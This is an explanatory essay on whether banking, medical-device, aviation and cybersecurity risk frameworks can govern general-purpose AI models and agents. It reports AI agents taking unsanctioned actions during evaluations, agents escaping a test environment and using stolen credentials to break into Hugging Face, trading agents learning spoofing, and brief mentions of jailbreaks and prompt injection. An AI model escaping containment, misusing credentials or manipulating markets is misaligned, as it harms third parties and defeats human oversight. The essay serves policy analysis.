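# Do Existing Sectoral Risk Frameworks Cover AI? Banking, Medical Devices, Aviation and Cybersecurity

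## Sectoral risk frameworks and general-purpose AI

A sectoral risk framework is the set of rules, guidance and standards that an industry's regulator uses to make firms identify, test and monitor risks, and to decide what they may put into use. Banks have one for the statistical models they use in lending and trading, and makers of medical devices and aircraft have their own. Cybersecurity frameworks serve a similar purpose but apply across industries. Most of these frameworks predate large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Regulators now have to decide whether these models need new rules or whether the existing ones are enough.

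Many governments rely heavily on existing institutions to govern AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil. Of the 101 instruments it examines, 25 govern a single sector rather than AI in general. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies it counts existed before they took on a role in AI.

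The frameworks differ greatly in detail, but they mostly share six elements. The regulator defines what it regulates, such as a "model", a "device" or a type of aircraft. Someone specifies the product's purpose, which in medicine means the manufacturer's intended use and in aviation can mean an operational design domain, the stated conditions within which a system has to work safely. The firm gathers evidence that the product does its job. A regulator, or a team inside the firm that did not build the product, approves it. After approval, the firm monitors changes in the product and the world around it. At each step, a named party is accountable for the result.

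### A credit scorecard

A credit scorecard is a formula that turns facts about a loan applicant into one number. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how lenders build one. Analysts collect old credit records and note which borrowers defaulted. A traditional rule of thumb is that the sample should contain at least 1,500 defaulted accounts. The analysts derive "characteristics" from the records, such as how often a borrower has paid late. They keep the ones that best predict repayment and give each a weight. The lender then applies the same weights to a new applicant's characteristics to get a score.

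All six jobs are easy for a credit-scoring model. The US Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has a regulation on these models. The regulation, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), defines a credit score as a number or category that a third party derives from a statistical tool to predict "the likelihood of certain credit behaviors, including default". This definition states the model's purpose, and the evidence required follows from it. The agency's notice in the Federal Register (2019) lists the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy, and its record of predicting defaults. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac carry out the approval in set phases, and each must publish its process.

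After that, time does the checking. Suppose a lender expected 3 in 100 borrowers in some band of scores to default within two years. Two years later it counts, and finds 6. The lender now knows that the scorecard has slipped, in which band and by how much, and can fit new weights. Nobody has to debate what a good answer would have looked like, because each borrower either paid or didn't. (The check does have a hole in it: the lender never learns how the applicants it turned away would have repaid.)

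*Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, by a US model risk manager, describes two decades of bank practice as resting on the assumption that "given defined inputs, a model produces a stable and repeatable output". That holds for most narrow models, meaning models that a developer trains for one stated task, including complex ones. Nobody can interpret the millions of numbers inside a neural network that finds tumours in scans, but a biopsy can still show whether it was right about a given patient. Simpler models are easier to assess, but the frameworks can also handle complex narrow models because the question stays fixed and the correct answer eventually becomes known.

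### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose model can do many tasks that its developer did not individually specify. Large language models are the main example. People also call such a model a foundation model when other firms build products on it. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many downstream systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, contrasts this with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones.

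The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is blurry. The *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to a variety of tasks. Schwab and colleagues point out that Singapore's framework instead covers models that generate content, so it includes a small generative tool but excludes a much more general model that generates nothing.

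The distinction between a model and a system also matters. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. A firm can narrow what a system does without narrowing what the model inside it can do. If a bank uses a language model only to sort complaints into five folders, the system has five possible outputs, and staff can check its sorting against their own. The model can still write software and discuss medicine, and whether anyone can use those abilities depends on how well the bank restricts access to the model.

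Three properties of general-purpose models make trouble for the six jobs.

Open-endedness means that a model accepts almost any input and produces outputs that nobody can list in advance. For example, a customer might ask a shop's delivery chatbot where her mattress is, then whether a baby can safely sleep on it, then the same question in Portuguese. A scorecard cannot take the second question as an input. EU lawmakers treat large generative models as the typical general-purpose model for much this reason, citing their "flexible generation of content" in *Recital 99* of the AI Act. Testers can only sample such a model's behaviour, and a pass on one wording is weak evidence about another. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

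An emergent capability is an ability that nobody specified or predicted and that people find only after training or deployment. For example, an office might buy an AI assistant to tidy up letters and then discover that it can also spot loopholes in contracts, which nobody had tested it on.

Researchers disagree about how to use the term "emergence". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish two meanings in the literature. Some researchers mean a sudden jump in ability as models get bigger. In one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Others mean any ability that developers did not explicitly train for. A follow-up study found that some of the sudden jumps become gradual improvements when success is measured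 on a finer scale, but other researchers doubt that this holds generally. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the matter as unsettled. Krakauer and colleagues would use the word more strictly, only for cases where good performance goes together with new, compressed representations inside the network.

Whether AI abilities grow smoothly or abruptly matters less to a regulator than one might expect. Smooth growth would help a developer anticipate a known danger that it already measures, but not an ability that nobody thought to measure.

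Agency is the capacity of a system to plan and take steps itself, using tools, accounts or other software. For example, an assistant asked to arrange dinner for six might read the calendars, pick a restaurant, email the guests and pay the deposit. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, adopts a definition under which a system has more agency the more it acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals and with little human intervention. An image classifier has very little agency, while a system with a lot of it counts as an agent.

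High-frequency trading programs have acted without a human in the loop for years, but they can only place and cancel orders. An agent that runs on a general-purpose model can write code, use the internet and set up further agents, so its designers can't easily predict how it will act. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

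### Scope, method and responsibility

One way to assess whether existing frameworks cover AI is to count the documents that discuss it. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, measured how often, and in how much detail, 684 US federal AI documents discuss 14 sectors and 24 risks. Finance and healthcare got comparatively little attention, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both as highly vulnerable. The researchers warn against reading this as a regulatory gap, because their dataset mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. A banking rule, for example, can bind a bank's use of AI without containing the term. A document can also discuss AI at length without protecting anyone.

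A more useful test of whether a framework covers a risk has three parts: its text must apply to the risk (scope), its procedures must be able to detect or limit the risk (method), and the party with the duty must be able to perform it (responsibility). A framework can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another.

AI can fall outside a risk framework because regulators exclude it or because firms classify it as something the framework doesn't cover. US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk when they revised it in April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that even under the older guidance, most banks had classed Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a productivity tool rather than a model. They therefore skipped validation,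 the independent check that a model performs as intended, and never had to determine whether the guidance's methods would work on Copilot.

A failure of method can occur even when a firm is within scope. Suppose a bank's chatbot spends a month giving thousands of customers wrong information about their mortgages. The bank already has duties to report suspicious transactions, data breaches and outages, and its compliance department files such reports every week. But the chatbot's errors are none of these, so those duties don't apply. Schwab and colleagues describe this as a general limit of the sectoral route, since a duty applies only to the events its drafters chose as triggers. A consumer-protection rule might still apply after enough customers have complained.

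Assigning responsibility fails when one party has the duty and another has the knowledge needed to fulfil it. A hospital that rents access to a language model may have to show that it understands the model's limits. The developer knows what the training data contained, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report* finds that much of this information remains undisclosed. Sectoral rules rarely apply to the developer. Of the 97 sectoral provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded, 25 apply to AI providers. Only four of those 25 require or recommend evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable.

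### Law, guidance and voluntary standards

The texts in a framework also differ in legal force. Binding law consists of statutes and regulations that a court or regulator can enforce. For example, US lenders may count an applicant's age in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound. The Federal Reserve (2010) lists the legal requirements for soundness, starting with data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants. Guidance describes what a regulator expects firms to do. Standards bodies, industry groups and companies write voluntary standards, which firms follow by choice unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Most risk management for general-purpose AI is still voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report* counts 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025.

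Guidance is the hardest of these to judge because its force depends on the body that issues it. In 2026, the US regulators wrote that non-compliance with their new model guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The central bank of the United Arab Emirates also issued a guidance note that year, but an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that a bank that ignores it risks its licence. None of the five financial-sector instruments in their study is a statute, yet 15 of the instruments' 21 provisions come from bodies with the power to enforce them. It therefore helps to check what happens to a firm that disregards a given framework.

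### What the frameworks assume

The scorecard meets five working assumptions so easily that it's hard to notice them:

- The product has a stated purpose. Without one, testers don't know what to test and regulators can't tell use from misuse.
- Someone can check the output, against later events or an agreed right answer. Test scores are a poor substitute. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in real use.
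- The product stays the same between approvals, or changes only in ways that somebody reviews. Developers of general-purpose models often keep adjusting them after release.
- The product acts through known channels. A scorecard sends a number to a loan officer or a lending program, and a control at that point catches everything.
- The responsible party has access to the evidence. A bank that built its own scorecard has the data, the weights and the people who chose them.

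The later sections test these one by one, but a framework may still work when one of them fails. Banks have always employed loan officers, whose judgement is among the most open-ended in finance, and the Federal Reserve observed in 2007 that such judgement was still the only practical method for the largest business loans. Banks control it through training, lending limits and second signatures, rather than trying to validate it as they would a formula.

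## The view that existing frameworks cover AI

Some people who say that existing frameworks cover AI think the rules suffice as written, and that regulators need only explain how they apply. Others think the rules will suffice once regulators and firms add controls for generative and agentic systems to the existing structure. The two views are easy to confuse because supporters of both oppose a separate AI regime and sometimes make both claims in the same letter. The views differ on whether a bank that already follows the rules has to do anything new when it adopts a language model.

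In finance, many advocates of this view are trade associations, whose members would bear the cost of new rules. Their arguments may still be right, but this interest makes the gaps they admit more informative than their general assurances.

### The case for the rules as written

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents US retail banks, told the White House science office that the federal framework is "well-positioned to accommodate AI". It wanted "tactical, common-sense enhancements" rather than an overhaul. A month earlier, Gorfine (2025) told a House subcommittee that existing frameworks are "largely fit-for-purpose" for AI risks. Gorfine runs an advisory firm and was previously chief innovation officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Harker (2026), who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, wrote *Bank examiners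 already have a good template for regulating AI* after federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for banks' AI. He thinks examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

The main argument for this view is that legal duties apply to what a firm does, whatever tool it uses. A lender may not discriminate by race, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model makes the decision. Gorfine gives the example of a chatbot that prevents a customer from reporting a fraudulent payment, for which the bank could be liable under consumer rules written without chatbots in mind. He also cites the case that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought, without an AI law, against Schwab subsidiaries that misled clients of an automated investment adviser about hidden fees.

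Governments have taken this position too. A British white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, guided by five shared principles. A month later, four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said jointly that their legal powers apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, told its members in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. By the same reasoning, a broker that lets an AI agent place trades has to supervise that trading as it would the rest of its business.

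Gorfine adds that rules aimed at a technology tend to be poorly targeted. His example is an SEC proposal, later withdrawn, on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics". Its definition was so broad that it covered tools that had existed for years. Firms using those tools would have faced stricter conflict rules than firms using older methods such as the telephone, which dishonest brokers have long used to cheat investors.

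I think this argument succeeds on scope, but it doesn't settle method.

A lender's duty not to discriminate clearly applies when it uses a language model, but the duty doesn't give the lender a way to find out whether the model discriminates. A lender using a scorecard can compare approval rates across groups and trace a difference to particular characteristics. If it uses a chatbot that discusses loans in free conversation, it first has to decide what to measure.

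Another argument is that harm arises from how AI is used, and the sector's regulator has the powers and experience to oversee that use. The same language model can summarise meeting notes or help decide who gets a mortgage, and these uses call for very different levels of care. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also starts from the use. Her questions include whether a tool does material work, how widely employees can access it, and whether it directly affects customers.

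Regulators can question banks about AI under powers they already have. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, writes that the Federal Reserve and the OCC now raise AI in every routine bank examination. Examiners press banks on higher-risk uses such as lending and sanctions screening. So far the agencies have mostly gathered facts and have not mandated particular practices.

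The weak point in this view is regulators' expertise. Gorfine himself cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that federal financial regulators significantly lack relevant technology skills. The Consumer Bankers Association also wants the agencies to close "AI knowledge gaps" among their staff. Both raise the problem to explain why examiners delay harmless tools, but the same lack of expertise will probably also make it hard for examiners to recognise unsafe ones.

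Supporters also argue that a separate AI regime would duplicate existing rules or conflict with them. Gorfine says that states have drafted AI laws without considering how they interact with federal financial regulation. According to PYMNTS's *AI Regulation*, the American Bankers Association and 21 state associations told the Treasury that any general federal AI law should override state requirements and spare banks "duplicative obligations". For example, a bank that uses one model to price car loans in twelve states might have to write twelve impact assessments on top of its validation report and fair-lending analysis, without making any loan fairer.

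Duplicate and conflicting rules are a real burden, but this argument depends on the other arguments, because a new rule duplicates an old one only if the old one already deals with the risk. Twelve conflicting state laws are also as good a reason to pass a single federal AI law as to pass no AI law.

Gorfine would also have regulators compare an AI system with the "highly imperfect" process it replaces, such as a telephone line with long waits and dropped calls, and wait to step in until they have identified actual risks that threaten material damage. That is sensible when harm is visible and reversible, but worse for errors that nobody notices or for an agent that can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts.

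### What its supporters concede

The 2011 US guidance on model risk defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". In its letter, the Consumer Bankers Association notes that a language model uses quantitative methods internally, but that it is "unclear" whether the text it generates counts as a quantitative estimate. If it doesn't, a bank could reasonably conclude that the guidance never applied to its chatbot.

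Models bought from vendors are a bigger problem. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that buys a model should get evidence from the vendor about how it was built, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. The association says that getting "even a portion" of this evidence for AI models can be challenging, particularly for a small or mid-size bank dealing with a large vendor.

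Existing law lets federal regulators examine functions that a third party performs for a bank, and the association wants them to do so more often when vendors withhold information. This may be the best answer on responsibility from the view that existing frameworks cover AI as written, because regulators can demand information from vendors that a small bank can only request. A company that processes a bank's payments plainly performs a function for the bank, but it is less clear whether a developer that sells the same model to every industry does.

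Several of the association's "enhancements" would also loosen the rules. It wanted regulators to confirm that certain forms of AI are not "models" and that the lowest-risk models don't always need independent review. The agencies went further in April 2026 by excluding generative and agentic AI. Bowman said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that novel technologies "may require a different approach". She expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of these systems.

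This complicates the as-written view, at least in US banking. Gorfine had called the model risk guidance a primary framework for banks' adoption of models, and the Consumer Bankers Association had said it contained "the right foundational building blocks". For generative AI, supporters now have to rely on the remaining frameworks, such as consumer law, cybersecurity and third-party risk guidance. Bowman calls the third-party guidance "vague in its scope and application", and the agencies are rewriting it.

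*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still manage the risk even without definitive guidance. An opinion piece in American Banker assigns the work to every existing governance function, from procurement to internal audit, but says they must all update their assumptions for machines that "act without being asked". It suggests testing whether a bank can name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. A bank could fail this test even if it complies with every rule that mentions models.

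### The record with narrow models

The best evidence for both views is that regulated industries have used narrow AI for decades. Gorfine writes that it clearly arrived in finance in the 1980s, when firms used it to analyse investment data. Firms began using it for fraud detection in the 1990s, and for consumer lending, compliance and cybersecurity in the 2000s. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, without a separate AI statute.

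These numbers show that the frameworks can process narrow AI at scale. They count authorisations, so they don't measure how well the products work after approval.

The history also fits the extension view better than the as-written view, as automated trading shows. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to Gorfine, Congress then strengthened the law against manipulative trading, including spoofing (placing orders that the trader intends to cancel), and regulators introduced new circuit breakers and rules on electronic trading risk. Trading algorithms stayed within the ordinary framework for financial markets, but Congress and regulators had to change that framework to cover them.

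Bank regulators issued their model risk guidance in 2011, after banks had been using models for many years. In 2021, the OCC published a handbook explaining that AI tools may fall under that guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association treats this as evidence that the guidance can accommodate AI. That is fair for a model that predicts defaults, but the evidence is much weaker for a system that writes letters or moves money, because its work is harder to check.

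### The case for extending the rules

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which brings together three trade associations from Europe, Asia and North America, gives the most developed version of the extension view. GFMA (2026) argues that firms should manage AI through their existing frameworks, "with targeted enhancements only where AI introduces genuinely distinct considerations". It accepts that generative and agentic AI introduce such considerations, including false outputs, autonomous action and prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions planted in material it reads.

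GFMA concedes more than the as-written view can easily allow:

- Some traditional model risk practices "may not be directly transposable" to generative and agentic AI. Most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers, which don't give access to their training data, testing methods or validation data.
- Approval before deployment is "insufficient" for systems whose effective capabilities may change afterwards. Firms also need to monitor behaviour while the system runs and to keep records that let them audit an agent's work across many steps.
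- A human review step is worth little if it exists only on paper, so firms should judge oversight by whether it works in practice.

Under the existing frameworks, a bank that uses an AI agent to resolve disputed card payments would already assess the supplier, restrict access to customer accounts and assign someone responsibility for the process. On the extension view, the bank would also log each step the agent takes, set up automatic alerts for when it behaves unusually, and test it by having staff try to trick it with instructions hidden in a customer's email. The same departments would run these controls and report to the same board.

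GFMA prefers such supplements to a new regime for practical reasons. Methods for governing agents are still immature, so rigid rules about particular technologies would "quickly become obsolete", while firms can revise their own controls after an incident or a supplier's update. Global banks also want one system they can use across countries. Finally, much of the protection against new threats still comes from established measures, and GFMA worries that firms will spend money on untested defences against extreme AI attacks while neglecting access controls and known software flaws.

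Regulators have started to produce supplements of this kind. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed twelve "sound practices" for AI. Four concern governance across the organisation, six cover the stages of development and deployment, and two deal with cyber and third-party risks (FSB, 2026). Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reports that the final version followed on 16 October. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group of US state bank supervisors has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could matter more than their modest form suggests. Bowman also favours the approach. In a July 2026 speech summarised by Orrick (2026), she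 described institutions enhancing their existing frameworks to handle lower-risk uses of AI.

According to PYMNTS, Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue that many US regulators already have the statutory powers to oversee AI in their fields. They give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can set safety standards for aircraft systems, including those that contain AI. Using these powers could be faster than creating an AI agency or waiting for Congress. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a 2024 CSET case study of commercial aviation that they wrote with two colleagues, also favours using existing powers, at least in the near term.

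Corrigan and Daniels distinguish legal authority from the ability to use it. They write that regulators "will need to overhaul software assurance procedures", along with their standards for testing and evaluation. They also urge agencies to assess their own capacity to govern AI, as the Department of Health and Human Services had already done. An aviation regulator may have the authority to demand proof that a system is safe without knowing what would count as proof. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, is addressing this by extending its rules in phases.

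One weakness of the extension view is that its supporters often want the supplements to be optional. GFMA asks the FSB to present its case studies and lists of controls as illustrations, and it opposes wording that would require human oversight in every case. The FSB agrees that its practices are not an international standard. It also said in June that it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some of them would help. A firm might therefore be able to skip a control that GFMA itself considers important without breaking any rule.

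The other weakness is that banks can't supply information they don't have. GFMA says that firms may lack the bargaining power to get it by contract, and that dependence on a few AI providers is a risk to the whole financial system that no single firm can manage. It hopes suppliers will adopt standard disclosures about their models. It also points to the UK's statutory regime for critical third parties, which lets financial regulators oversee important suppliers directly. One of GFMA's own examples of how to close the largest gap it finds is therefore new law, although it is financial law and not an AI act.

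### What each view predicts

Under both views, the frameworks will keep working for narrow models with a stated task and a checkable answer. The views differ on general-purpose models.

| Issue | If the rules suffice as written | If the rules suffice once extended |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Regulators apply current rules to language models and agents without exempting them | Regulators fill any exemption with supplements that firms actually follow |
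| Validation | Firms can check a chatbot with the methods they use for other models | Those methods miss serious errors, but added tests and monitoring find them |
| Change after approval | Current rules trigger a review when a developer updates its model | Firms need earlier notice and continuous monitoring, and these catch harmful changes in time |
| Autonomous action | Ordinary supervision and access limits contain an agent | Agents need extra controls while they run, and the controls work |
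| Suppliers | Firms get the evidence by contract, or regulators use their existing powers to obtain it | Standard disclosures give firms enough evidence without a new law for developers |

The view that existing frameworks cover AI as written is easier to test. US model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which already counts against this view on scope, although the other frameworks could still cover those systems. Not everyone expects them to, and Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies.

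Supporters of the view that existing frameworks can be extended to cover AI could answer almost any failure by proposing another supplement, so the view is testable only if they accept some limit on what supplements can fix. Evidence should count against the view when a risk remains after firms apply the added controls, when nobody knows how to build the control the risk requires, or when only the developer could operate that control and no sectoral rule binds the developer.

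## The view that general-purpose models fall outside

Critics of both views think a supplement can't fix the problem, because sectoral frameworks start from a stated purpose and a set of working conditions, which a general-purpose model lacks. A framework's tests, approvals and monitoring all refer back to these. On this view, adding controls to an existing framework solves little, because nobody has defined the limits the controls should enforce.

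A tumour detector and a credit scorecard both have a stated purpose, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

### Hazard analysis without a boundary

Heidy Khlaaf makes the engineering case for this view in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits. She had models such as GPT-3 in mind, which are primitive by current standards, but her argument is about how engineers assess risk and doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

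Khlaaf begins with the meaning of "safety". AI developers often treat a model as safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers ask instead whether a system harms people, property or the environment, which it can do while working as intended. For example, a self-driving car that keeps to its route still needs a separate requirement to stop for pedestrians.

Engineers find these requirements through hazard analysis. They list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, and rate each one by its probability and severity. They then add safeguards and rate the hazards again, repeating until the remaining risk is acceptable. Khlaaf gives a sample entry for a skin cancer classifier whose training images don't properly represent some groups of patients. The hazard arises when someone uses the classifier on a patient who isn't white, and the potential harm is a missed cancer.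 Khlaaf rates the risk as critical and probable.

That entry makes sense only because the classifier has a known use. Someone who knew only that a model "answers questions about images" couldn't say whom it might harm, how badly or how often.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars assess a car's risks within a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain, because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf writes that the lack of such a domain for general models, which have so many applications, has made their risk "intractable" to evaluate.

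Her proposed method asks assessors to work through five categories (application, users, part of the system, protected characteristics and assets) and consider how the entries interact. Counting only the main headings, there are about 6,000 combinations for one field, such as health, and over 100,000 for the 17 fields on her list. Assessors could quickly dismiss most of these, but only once they know the field.

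She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody has a standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every possible use.

Khlaaf concludes that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The paper doesn't call for a ban, but its conclusion comes close to implying one. If hospitals and power stations should only use equipment whose risks someone has bounded, then a general-purpose model shouldn't be used in safety-critical work until someone has confined it to a defined task and assessed it for that task.

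The argument is convincing about the model as a whole. A hospital can't judge from a high score on a general test whether a model will write its discharge letters safely. It's less clear how much of the argument still applies once the hospital has chosen to use the model for discharge letters, since there is then only one application to consider.

Some of the problems Khlaaf identifies remain after this narrowing. Engineers build confidence in ordinary software with techniques such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. She argues that these techniques don't carry over to machine learning, because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She also treats estimating the probability that a model will fail as an open problem, which leaves half of every risk rating uncertain. Both problems affect narrow models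 too, but a clinic can largely avoid them by comparing a model's readings of ten thousand scans with the biopsy results. Before it can run a similar test on discharge letters, it has to decide what counts as an error.

Khlaaf also doubts that cybersecurity methods can fill the gap. In threat modelling, analysts work out how an attacker might compromise a system so that they can protect it from its surroundings, but with AI, people often need protection from the system itself.

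Her employer at the time, Trail of Bits, made a related point about audits in its *ToB NTIA Comments*. A US agency had asked whether AI accountability practices can have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. Trail of Bits answered that they can, but only for "already specified claims". For example, an auditor could check a claim that a chatbot refuses to recommend drug doses, but not a claim that it is safe in general.

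### Static assumptions in bank model risk management

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, make a similar case about finance. They argue that model risk management assumes static, well-specified algorithms, and that each of its main stages fails for generative and agentic AI:

- Banks rate a model's risk on the assumption that the model and its data will stay much the same.
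- They validate the model once, before use, although a generative system can answer the same question differently each time and an agent can adapt to its surroundings.
- They then review it periodically, often by hand, although the paper argues that these systems need oversight in real time.

The paper is most persuasive on how agents interact. Suppose a bank tests a trading agent in January and finds no sign of market manipulation. By March the agent is trading against agents from nine other firms, and it learns, without being taught, that placing and cancelling orders moves prices in its favour. The January test was sound, but the bank had no way to test its agent against competitors' systems. In the paper's own case study, this kind of manipulation, called spoofing, also emerges among several trading agents.

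Kurshan and colleagues would therefore divide oversight into four layers. Software running alongside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds. The firm would combine data from all its models and enforce its own policies. Regulators would run AI agents that search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors would provide a further check.

Most large language models in use change only when the developer updates them or somebody alters the data and tools around them, so the paper overstates part of the problem when it describes them as learning continuously. The monitoring agents it proposes would also need validation, since an attacker could take over a regulator's monitoring agent as well as a bank's trading agent. The paper recommends a variety of independent monitors for this reason.

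Kurshan and colleagues call these systems "impossible to regulate or govern" with traditional model risk management, but they describe the design they propose as compatible with current model risk rules. Supporters of extending the existing frameworks could accept much of that design.

### The charge that regulators wait and see

Other critics object mainly to how regulators use the frameworks. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), British MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of taking a "wait and see" approach. According to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*, an FCA official had told policymakers that the existing regime gave the regulator "enough regulatory bite" without new rules for AI. But the committee found that the three authorities were exposing consumers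 and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". Its chair, Meg Hillier, wrote that she wasn't confident the system was prepared for a major AI-related incident.

The Treasury Committee published the authorities' replies in April, in *AI in financial services* (2026). All three authorities rejected the “wait and see” label and said that existing frameworks already apply to AI, as Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*.

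Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the evidence the regulators offered. The Bank of England pointed to its 2023 model risk principles, which apply to any technology but include factors relevant to AI. Its supervisors had made AI adoption a priority for 2026, and its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agentic AI in payments and markets. The FCA cited its existing rules on consumer protection and senior managers' accountability.

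Regulators seem to have become more active since then. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

This is a fair answer to the charge of inactivity, but it doesn't show that the rules work. The Bank of England was still pursuing simulations to learn when AI trading agents might all move in the same direction and make a crisis worse. Until it knows that, it can't be sure its current rules would stop them from doing so.

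The committee had asked the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under the UK's critical third parties regime by the end of 2026. The government already had the legal power to do this, but the Treasury replied that it was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions about which providers to include that year.

### Harm outside any approved use

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate AI development directly. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) summarises the incidents they cited. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta later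 acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open web and acted dangerously and unlawfully. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving goals and can lead it to take reckless measures.

The Hugging Face incident strongly supports one part of the critics' case, that frameworks which begin when a regulated firm adopts a product miss risks that arise earlier. OpenAI's agents were in a test, so no bank, hospital or airline's approval process could have stopped them. The incident is much weaker evidence about banking rules themselves, although the letter warned that unchecked AI could soon threaten the financial system.

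ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026) quotes the attorneys general as saying that they were already working to hold developers accountable under existing state laws. But they also wanted federal oversight "to prevent future disasters", and preventing them requires checks before anything goes wrong.

Their demands mostly concern developers. They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents with the findings made public, and safety leaders who can make decisions without having to maximise profit. They also wanted international cooperation to pace AI development, and no federal override of state laws.

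In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), Keith Ellison argues that the government regulates everything from aircraft to aspirin and should regulate AI too. The comparison is awkward because regulators approve aspirin for particular uses and aircraft as particular designs. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model comes with no such limits.

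*Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) describes a related gap in banking. A coalition of global banks thinks AI agents that shop for consumers could expose card details and weaken payment security, and warns that their use risks outpacing consumer protections and industry standards. Although a bank can validate an agent it deploys itself, it may know very little about one a customer has chosen.

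### What critics want instead

The critics' arguments support three different remedies.

Banning general-purpose models from critical uses follows most directly from Khlaaf's argument, at least for tasks that nobody has managed to bound. A ban also doesn't depend on test methods that don't exist yet. But regulators would have to decide what counts as critical, which would be difficult. For example, a hospital might bar a language model from diagnosing patients while its staff use the same model to summarise the notes that doctors base their diagnoses on.

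The attorneys general want to regulate the developer. A developer has information that its customers lack, and it can fix a fault once for thousands of firms. *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI* (Tyson, 2026) reports on a Senate bill that would go further and pause AI research until the government creates a federal department to regulate it. But even with excellent federal testing of a model, a hospital wouldn't know whether its discharge letters were accurate.

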